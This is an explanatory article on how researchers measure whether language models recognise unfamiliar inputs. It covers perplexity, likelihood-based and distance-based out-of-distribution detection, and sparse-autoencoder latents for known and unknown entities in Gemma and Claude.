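# Whether language models recognise unfamiliar inputs, and how this is measured

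## What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes one number zᵢ for every token i in the vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

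A sampling procedure then picks a token according to the probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers this way.

This procedure always makes some next token available, whether the text is about Paris or a town that never existed, because the exponential of any number is positive and the probabilities add up to one. Anthropic, which develops Claude, points out in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that a model in training also always has to guess the next word. Unlike a database, which can return an empty row for a missing entry, a language model can only produce more text. "I don't know" is one possible string of tokens, and it competes with all the others.

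Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through an enormous body of text and adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues documents. If the document is a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages do both. In post-training, developers train the base model on instructions paired with good responses and reward the responses that people prefer. This produces the assistant that users meet. Developers also do most of their work on abstention, meaning declining to answer in whole or in part, during post-training. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of that work, found hardly any attempts to teach abstention during pretraining.

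### From dog breeds to most of the internet

An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the training data rarely or never contained. The idea is clear for a classifier. If someone shows a photograph of a cat to a network that sorts photographs into dog breeds, no correct output exists, because "cat" is not among the network's labels. Anyone who has the list of labels can see that. The network will still name a breed, quite possibly with high confidence.

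The strict definition in *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), another survey, is essentially the same: data that belong to none of the training classes. The survey calls identifying such data "generally very difficult, if not impossible" for a language model. The training text is so large that nobody can say precisely what it lacks, and developers often don't disclose it. A model that generates text also has no list of classes to check against.

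Language models are trained in several stages, which further complicates what counts as unfamiliar. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls an input out-of-distribution for a given stage if it is improbable under that stage's data. The paper gives the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining may have covered the code thoroughly while post-training never covered the format, in which case the model fails to follow the instruction even though it has the relevant knowledge.

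Unfamiliarity starts to matter when a good answer needs something that neither the prompt nor the training supplied. A new string of words is not enough, because most long sentences are new and models cope with them. Suppose a user defines a "dorvel" as a hollow glass ball and asks what happens when one falls on a stone floor. The word is new, but the prompt and ordinary text about glass contain everything needed to answer that it breaks.

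Researchers have mostly used proxies for unfamiliar inputs. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early trustworthiness test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, used unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English, and questions about events after the training data was collected. The questions about later events are a much better proxy, because Shakespeare's writing is common on the web.

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, took a stricter approach by training a small network of 25 million parameters only on TinyStories, a corpus of simple stories written by GPT-4 with almost no typos. A misspelled story is therefore out-of-distribution for that network, though not for a commercial model. Yet typos in 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, still cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, from 66.7% to 51.0%.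 A drop in accuracy therefore can't define unfamiliar input.

A third approach is to count how often a name appears in a training corpus. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, searched Dolma, a public corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for exact matches of each candidate name. They treated names with at least 500 matches as common, names with no more than 15 as rare, and names they had generated that had no matches as non-existent. Only one of the models they tested, OLMo-7B, was trained on Dolma, so for the others the counts are an estimate of how often each name appeared in training.

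### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The first kind is an unfamiliar script or symbol system, such as a page in the Cherokee syllabary given to a model trained almost entirely on English text. Many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, can break any character into bytes, so the model can still process the page and produce a continuation. But it lacks knowledge of the script itself, regardless of whether it knows the facts on the page.

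An input can also be unfamiliar because it contains an object from a category the model never met in training. For example, a model trained on horses and dogs but never cats could describe a cat from a picture or a description as a furry animal with four legs, but would have no name for it. It is hard to confirm that a real input is unfamiliar in this way. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, measures overlap with training data. It estimates with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten open models overlap by no more than 5% with its set of unusual images. However, the images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so an object's setting or what it is paired with is unusual more often than the object itself.

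The third kind is an entity that is real but rare, such as a municipal election in Amarante, a town in northern Portugal. Probably few English documents discuss these elections in detail. The fourth kind is an invented entity, such as PhantomBench's "Polish Amarante municipal election", which Jung and Gonen's program assembled from pieces of real names.

A question about a rare name has a factual answer, while a question about an invented name mistakenly assumes that the name refers to something real. The difference may be slight for a model, since its training data contained almost nothing about either. Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type. Abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with abstention on rare names, but only 0.322 with abstention on common names.

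All four kinds tend to fall outside a model's knowledge boundary, the line between what it can answer correctly from its own parameters and what it cannot. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) defines this boundary formally. Let Q be the set of all question-and-answer pairs (q, a) that express a piece of knowledge k. The parameters contain k if the model's probability P(a | q) exceeds a threshold ε for at least one pair in Q. The knowledge is robust to wording if P(a | q) exceeds ε for every pair that a tester tries. Some knowledge meets only the first condition, so the model produces it under one phrasing but not another. A piece of knowledge lies outside the boundary if people know it but P(a | q) stays below ε for every pair, and further outside if nobody knows it, which leaves Q empty.

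No tester can try every phrasing, so a run of wrong answers suggests but doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. What a model knows also differs from what is familiar to it. A model may get a person's birth year wrong even though the name appeared thousands of times in its training data, and it may correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in any training document.

### When the trouble is in the question

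A model may be unable to answer a question for reasons unrelated to its training. "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" has no single objective answer. "When did The Office end?" is ambiguous because there was a British series and an American one. "Why did Einstein turn down the Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since he accepted it, even though Einstein appears often in training data. False premises are common in real questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) used a collection of questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which had a false premise.

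Invented entities overlap with this last group. "Where did the Polish Amarante municipal election take place?" falsely assumes there was an election, while "Was there such an election?" can be correctly answered "no". The same model can respond very differently to the two wordings.

Wen and colleagues score the two problems separately. One score, a(x), indicates whether question x can be answered at all. Another, c(x, y), is the model's confidence in a particular answer y. A system should abstain if either score falls below its threshold. A third score covers harmful requests.

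This builds on an older distinction in statistics between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as one learns more. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mostly on English that faces a language with little written material, where more text in that language would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or situation itself, and learning more does not reduce it. For example, a model cannot learn from more text how a fair coin will land, or which Office a user had in mind.

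*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested whether 18 models could identify why they were unable to answer a question. For each of more than 3,500 questions, the model had to give an answer, output "Data Uncertain" if the question was at fault, or output "Model Uncertain" if the question was fine but beyond its abilities. "Data Uncertain" was correct for questions that the researchers knew to be unanswerable. "Model Uncertain" was correct whenever the model had failed on an answerable question, so the questions it applied to differed from model to model.

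The study scores each label with F1, which combines precision (how often the label was right when the model used it) with recall (how often the model used the label when it should have). On knowledge questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 for "Data Uncertain" and 4.0 for "Model Uncertain", while Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 and 29.0. Under the study's formula, a program that always printed "Data Uncertain" would score 66.7 for that label, with perfect recall and a precision of one half, and Qwen3-8B barely beats that. Ren and colleagues' reading of the higher scores as reasonable performance therefore seems generous. OpenAI's GPT-4o did much better, with 78.2 and 66.6, and a program that always gave the same label could not score well on both. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

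Models mistook flaws in a question for their own inability to answer it, and vice versa. One problem said that Marissa makes ¾ as much chocolate in an hour as Ruiz makes in two, and asked for the total after 12 hours without giving either rate. Models often introduced symbols for the missing rates and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out. Another question asked which joke somebody had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. This question has a definite answer, but models that could not give it frequently called the question vague. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not reliably help. On hard mathematics, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 on "Model Uncertain" and the reasoning version scored 0.0, although their accuracy was almost the same. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning gives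 models a strong expectation that a solution exists.

Outside observers also have trouble separating the two sources. A common method generates several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each, and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) show how a model's ignorance can distort this measurement. If a model has learned the end date of only one version of The Office, it may give that date for both, and the method misses the ambiguity. They propose counting the distinct interpretations instead of comparing the answers.

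### Perplexity, linear probes and AUROC

Three tools come up constantly in research on unfamiliar input. Perplexity measures how improbable a model finds a text of N tokens x₁, …, x_N:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

A model that split its probability evenly between 50 tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 50. A higher value means the text was harder to predict. Unfamiliar content can raise perplexity, but so can odd wording about familiar things.

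A linear probe is a small classifier whose input is a network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. Researchers collect an activation vector h for each of many labelled inputs, such as real and invented names. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts the label, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe also predicts the labels of new inputs, the activations contain the label information in a simple form.

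AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well any such score s separates two classes. It is the probability that a random item x⁺ from one class scores higher than a random item x⁻ from the other, Pr[s(x⁺) > s(x⁻)], so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Nahum and colleagues' detector of ambiguous questions reached 0.63, against 0.61 for the older method, which suggests the problem is hard. AUROC measures only ranking, not calibration, which is whether, for example, answers with a stated confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time.

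A high AUROC needs a control, because a probe may be picking up differences in wording. On SelfAware, a widely used set of answerable and unanswerable questions, Wagner's probes reached 0.97 to 0.99 in five models. A simple classifier that used only the words of the questions, without a language model, reached 0.87 because the two groups of questions use different vocabulary. Ren and colleagues took their unanswerable knowledge questions from SelfAware and the answerable ones from elsewhere, so some of the success with "Data Uncertain" may also come from wording.

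### Present, used, reported

The question of whether a model "recognises" an unfamiliar input has three parts. The first is whether the model has a signal, meaning a measurable internal state that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The second is whether it uses that signal when it produces its answer. The third is whether it reports the signal, so that its expressions of doubt depend on it.

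In one well-known case, a model seems both to recognise unfamiliar names and to use that recognition when answering. Anthropic found internal features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond to well-known names such as Michael Jordan and suppress the model's default tendency to decline. The model declined to answer about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, but when the researchers switched the familiarity features on, it made up the claim that Batkin plays chess. This is the strongest kind of evidence that the model uses the signal, because changing the signal changed the answer.

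A model can contain a signal without visibly using it, so detecting the signal with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses it. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. These were errors rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the same reasoning applies. The probes detected the corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but they were close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would end in a wrong final answer. This doesn't prove that the models didn't use the signal, because a signal that is equally strong in every corrupted chain can't distinguish between them.

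Models can also use confidence information that they don't fully report. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, in four models, confidence computed from token probabilities correlated only weakly (about 0.3 to 0.4) with the confidence the models stated when asked. Each measure helped predict whether a model would abstain even after controlling for the other, so the stated number left out part of what went into the decision. It also isn't clear that stated confidence is about correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that it was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right.

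## Whether low probability reveals an unfamiliar input

The simplest candidate for a familiarity signal is the probability a model gives an input. Training raises the probability of data like the training data, so one might expect very different inputs to have low probability. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could estimate how probable each input is under its training data and refuse to make predictions for the improbable ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this idea on modern image models in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), and found that the models sometimes give unfamiliar images higher probability than familiar ones.

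### House numbers scored higher than the training photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a model that can compute the exact likelihood of any image, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things like frogs, horses and trucks. They then compared unseen CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Their measure was bits per dimension:

BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

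D is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for a 32 × 32 picture in three colours. A lower figure means a more probable image. The figure is the logarithm of perplexity, with colour values in place of tokens. The unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per value and the house numbers 2.389. The difference comes to about 3,300 bits over 3,072 values, so the model gave an average house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of an average photograph of the kind it had trained on.

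The same thing happened with models trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. It also happened with two other kinds of model, including PixelCNN, which predicts an image one value at a time much as a language model predicts tokens. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But when a model was trained on house numbers instead, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would hope.

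Part of the explanation is that the house numbers vary less. If two datasets have the same average image, then the difference in their expected log-likelihoods is approximately

E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[ H (Σ_q − Σ_p*) ]

where p* is the training distribution, q is the other one, the Σs are their covariance matrices and H contains the second derivatives of log p at the average image. Near a peak, log p curves downwards, so the dataset with the smaller variance scores higher. House numbers have a similar average to CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colours. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that fading images towards grey, which shrinks the variance, raised their likelihood. The approximation is crude, though, and they could only work it out fully for a restricted version of Glow.

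Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, offered a broader explanation, that simple images receive high likelihoods. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks of pixels, the images became simpler and their likelihood rose. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size was below −0.9. Compressed file size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the models did.

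Text shows a similar pattern. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexity of a few generated passages under OLMo2-13B, an open language model. A repetitive passage and one with very simple words and grammar had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" to describe a sound had the highest. A plainly worded passage about something absent from the model's training data could therefore look more familiar by this measure than an ornate passage about Paris.

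### The most probable sequence is not a typical one

A biased coin illustrates another reason to distrust high likelihood. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with ten tails is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, times less probable. But about 17 trillion sequences have exactly ten tails, so that number of tails comes up 13% of the time. Someone who sees 100 heads should suspect a different coin, perhaps one with two heads, even though no other sequence is as probable with the original coin.

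Information theorists call a sequence typical if its information content per flip, −(1/N) log₂ p, is close to the average for that source, which is the entropy H. For this coin H is 0.469 bits. A sequence with ten tails has exactly that value, while 100 heads has only 0.152. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test that flags a batch of M inputs if

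| −(1/M) Σₘ log p(xₘ) − H | > ε

"Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality" describes a test that can flag a batch of inputs for being too probable as well as too improbable. The test compares the batch's average negative log-probability with the model's entropy, estimated from the training set, and flags the batch if the difference exceeds a threshold chosen using held-out data. With Glow, an image model, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%.

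The test did much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with more categories, flagging only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each. For some other pairs of datasets the likelihoods overlapped almost perfectly, so no threshold could have separated them. This can happen because the test only measures total probability. With the coin, ninety heads followed by ten tails looks arranged but still passes. The test also needs a batch, which is a serious drawback for a chatbot, since a user might ask about one invented town and then move on.

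Typicality may not explain the original failure. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the models might be estimating the densities badly. Some models of another type do give these outliers a lower likelihood.

### Comparing with a background model

If simplicity inflates the likelihood, one repair is to measure the simplicity separately and subtract it. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained two models. One learned from the ordinary data. The other learned from copies in which random changes, usually to 10–20% of the values, had destroyed most of the meaningful structure. The score is

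LLR(x) = log p_θ(x) − log p_θ₀(x)

where θ is the ordinary model and θ₀ the background model. If both models learn things like empty backgrounds equally well, those contributions cancel, and what remains is how much the specific content resembles the training data.

The AUROC for telling images of clothing from handwritten digits rose from 0.089, which means the inputs were ranked almost entirely backwards, to 0.994. For telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. The results were much weaker on DNA from types of bacteria discovered after the training data's cutoff, where the AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The researchers also tuned the background model using other out-of-distribution data, although they showed that simulated data could be used instead.

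Serrà and colleagues used an ordinary image compressor as the background model, so they didn't have to train a second network. This also corrected the failure on house numbers, but with PixelCNN++ it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 only from 0.526 to 0.535. Both repairs seem to work best when the unfamiliar images are obviously different from the training images.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a more basic reason to expect trouble. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x came from some other source are

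p(other | x) / p(training | x) = [p(x | other) / p(x | training)] × [p(other) / p(training)]

Even a perfect likelihood model gives only p(x | training). Suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unfamiliar data follow one centred on 2. The true training curve gives −2 and 2 equally low probability, although 2 is much more likely to come from the unfamiliar data. A wrong curve centred far to the left would separate the two sources better. A background model is in effect a guess at p(x | other), which is hard to estimate for inputs that nobody has anticipated.

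When a large language model has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower set of texts, the original model can serve as the background model. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio of the likelihoods under the fine-tuned and original models to spot questions outside a specialised system's field. The paper argues that this works because the original model's training already covered the outside material. That is a reason to doubt the method would help with material new to both models.

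### Distance from the training data in summarisation and translation

Several of the researchers behind the likelihood ratio later studied models that turn one text into another, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). Their summariser was PEGASUS, a Google model, fine-tuned on BBC articles with short summaries. When it received CNN articles, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary.

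The perplexity of the output given the input, the obvious score, measures how predictable a summary is once the model has the article. It can miss an unfamiliar article, because such an article can still lead to a very predictable summary. Summaries of the unfamiliar CNN and Daily Mail articles had lower perplexity than summaries of the BBC articles.

The alternative was to look at the model's embeddings, the vectors it computes for each token. The method averages the final-layer vectors of the input into a single vector z, does this for 10,000 training articles, and fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The Mahalanobis distance of a new article is then

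MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales each direction by how much the training articles vary along it. A shift of 5 along a direction with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the distance, while the same shift along a direction with a standard deviation of 10 adds 0.25. The relative version, RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z), subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to general web text, for much the same reason as the likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues computed the same scores for the output.

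These were the AUROCs for separating other collections from unseen BBC articles:

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues (SAMSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Relative input distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Relative output distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

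When used to detect inputs unfamiliar to an English–French translation model, perplexity scored between 0.343 and 0.657 across nine collections of text. Relative input distance scored between 0.798 and 0.969 on eight of them but only 0.389 on legal texts, which shared more of their words with the training data than any other collection did.

A model may still summarise an unfamiliar article well, so withholding every such summary would discard some good ones. Ren and colleagues therefore used the scores for selective generation, showing only the outputs that are likely to be good. They ranked all the examples by perplexity and by distance, converted each rank to a percentile and added the two. For example, an article at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance scores 135, so the system would withhold its summary before that of an article at the 70th and 30th percentiles,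 which scores 100. The operator chooses what fraction of summaries to withhold.

To check this, people rated 400 summaries from four of the collections. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Perplexity had a τ of 0.256 with quality on BBC articles but only 0.068 on chat dialogues, so it was less informative on the unfamiliar inputs. Across all four collections, τ was 0.300 for perplexity, 0.385 for relative output distance and 0.415 for the sum of the two. On BBC articles alone, distance had a τ of only 0.053, which suggests that it mostly separated the collections from one another and did little to identify the good summaries within a collection.

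### Later tests, including on large language models

Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, repeated much of the 2022 experiment and pointed out that averaging the token vectors can hide the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. For example, a familiar text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) has the same average, (0, 0), as an unfamiliar one with tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Their method instead learns which tokens to weight. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, it reached an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.690 for plain input distance.

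Hofmann and colleagues' translation results are harder to reconcile with the earlier ones, because perplexity reached an AUROC of 0.913 on computing texts, where Ren and colleagues had reported 0.343. The two teams used the same architecture and training corpus, but one trained its model for 100,000 steps and the other for 2 million, so perplexity's usefulness may depend heavily on such details. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a sentence has fewer acceptable translations than an article has summaries, but this can't explain a difference between two translation experiments.

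With large language models, distance-based scores work well when the unfamiliar text is very different from the familiar text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found that LLaMA models of every size separated very different kinds of text almost perfectly without fine-tuning, but only the largest, with 65 billion parameters, did well on closely related kinds. Detecting false answers is a different task, and *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) says that such scores had previously performed notably poorly on generated text. To improve them, it computes distances for each token at many layers, then trains a regression to combine them with the output's probability.

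Perplexity carries some information about how familiar an input is to a language model. Probably the best evidence is *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), which found that the perplexity of a statement under OLMo correlated strongly with how often its word sequences appeared in Dolma, OLMo's training corpus. But the correlation doesn't distinguish unfamiliar subjects from odd wording.

Averaging can also hide a single low-probability token. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 999 a probability of 1, the perplexity of the whole text is about 1.005, barely above the minimum of 1. In an answer about an invented town, the false founding date might be only a few tokens out of several hundred. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves a related result for a wide class of language models. It shows that if a model copies some sufficiently long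 sequence correctly and with high confidence, there must be another that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. The paper confirmed the effect in Google's Gemma 3 4B, using strings of bits.

Distance measures can also miss unfamiliar inputs, because they can only use features that the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The training had not required the network to represent what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of just 0.537.

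### The detector is outside the generator

In these experiments, a program outside the model detects unfamiliar inputs. Engineers collect the vectors, fit the Gaussian and choose the threshold, and none of this affects the model as it writes. When Ren and colleagues' system abstains, either it hides a summary the model has already written or the operator switches the feature off.

A high AUROC shows that the network's states contain information about familiarity. The summariser's vectors distinguished CNN articles from BBC ones fairly well, yet the model still produced copyright notices as summaries. The model may have ignored the difference, or the difference may have caused the strange output. Finding out which would take an intervention like the one Anthropic performed on Claude's familiarity features.

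## Familiarity signals inside the network

To find out whether a model uses a familiarity signal, researchers need to locate the signal precisely enough to change it without disturbing much else. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found directions in the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, that separate names a model can recall facts about from names it can't. They repeated much of the work in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Strengthening one direction made Gemma decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player, and strengthening another made it invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist.

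### How a sparse autoencoder works

For every token, a language model keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, which each layer reads and updates. Single numbers in this vector rarely have a clear meaning. Models seem to represent far more concepts than the vector has numbers, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Because any one text involves only a few of these concepts, it is possible to work out which ones are present.

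A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns to do this. It turns the vector x into a much longer list of numbers a(x), nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

a(x) = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a(x)·W_dec + b_dec

JumpReLU replaces any number below a learned threshold with zero and leaves the others alone. With a threshold of 2, for example, 1.5 becomes 0 and 3 stays 3. Training minimises

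‖x − x̂‖² + λ·‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector. The second adds a penalty of λ for each non-zero entry in the list. Researchers call each entry a latent or a feature. Latent j has a row dⱼ in W_dec, which is a direction in the residual stream. The autoencoder therefore describes each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions. One published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 latents.

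The autoencoder is trained without labels, and researchers work out what each latent means afterwards from the texts that activate it. A linear probe is trained on labels such as "real" and "invented", and will use anything in the activations that happens to predict them.

### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model on facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels measure recall, so a famous film would count as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. Lucky guesses could also make an unfamiliar city count as known.

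They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name, where the model has just read the whole name. The separation score of latent j is

sⱼ = fⱼ(known) − fⱼ(unknown)

where f is the share of entities that activate it. A latent that is active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. For unknown-entity latents, the subtraction runs the other way. To find latents that work for every kind of name, the researchers ranked each one by its lowest score across the four entity types. They also excluded any that responded to more than 2% of random tokens.

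The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top unknown-entity latent responded to the made-up player "Wilson Brown" and to slightly altered famous names, including "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top known-entity latent responded to the correct versions.

A latent chosen as the best of hundreds of thousands may have scored well by chance, so it needs to be tested on new names. Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-entity latent activated on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama. The known-entity latent activated on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The latents clearly carry over to new names, but in the Gemma models the unknown-entity latent missed almost half the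 songs. Some of the titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, perhaps as ordinary phrases.

Another worry is that the latents merely track how predictable each token is. Ferrando and colleagues compared the two in ordinary web text and found correlations of no more than 0.07, which they considered negligible. But Gemma 2 2B's known-entity latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens, which limits how strongly it can correlate with predictability. If we treat the latent as either on or off, and suppose its tokens were a full standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would be only about 0.08. The measured value was 0.067, so the tokens that activate this latent may be considerably more predictable than others. The same model's unknown-entity latent had a correlation of zero, which is better evidence that it doesn't merely track predictability.

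### Making a model decline or invent

Steering means adding a latent's direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x ← x + α·dⱼ

Ferrando and colleagues added the known-entity and unknown-entity directions in the chat versions of the models, at the last token of the name and the tokens that close the user's turn. They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted the replies that contained common phrases for declining to answer. With the unknown-entity direction added, Gemma 2 2B declined almost every time for all four entity types. The known-entity direction had a much smaller effect, slightly reducing how often the model declined.

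They also edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-entity direction. Gemma 2 2B then declined to answer far less often. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that the model uses the signal, because it shows that ordinary refusals depend on this direction, whereas adding a large vector shows only that the direction can cause refusals.

The added vectors were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. One example used Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model gave his birthplace as "Berlin, Germany". At a strength of 100 it gave only "Germany", and at 200 it replied that it lacked access to such information. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths some replies began with stray characters. The results were also weaker in the other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding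 the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals.

The autoencoders were trained on the base models, which had not been trained to decline questions. Yet the directions found with these autoencoders controlled refusals in the chat models. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably connected refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed.

The signal also affects recall. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gather information from a name's tokens at its last token, and later heads fetch facts from there. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one later head promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. The later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to known names, while adding the known-entity direction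 increased it. The reduction was less reliable in Gemma 2 9B, where the top unknown-entity latent reduced attention significantly more than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, though the second-ranked latent did so in nine.

The signal had less influence on what the model reported about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" an entity, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Steering moved the balance between "yes" and "no" in the expected direction, but the known-entity latent had only a slight effect.

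### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin in Claude

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model in which Anthropic found the familiarity features described earlier, seems to arrive at a refusal differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into features. They then drew attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature raised or lowered the others on a given prompt.

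Researchers asked Claude to name, in one word, the sport Michael Batkin plays. Features related to sports pushed Claude towards naming a sport. Features that respond to any conversation between a human and an assistant activated a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". The name also activated "unknown name" features, partly through a feature that responds to first names in general, and the "unknown name" features strengthened the "can't answer" group. Nothing suppressed this group, so it outweighed the sports features and Claude apologised.

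When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude starts from the same tendency to decline, but features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress "can't answer". The features for Jordan and a general push towards naming a sport then both support "Basketball". The tendency to decline depends on the conversation format. When Claude continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside that format, it wrote "Pickleball".

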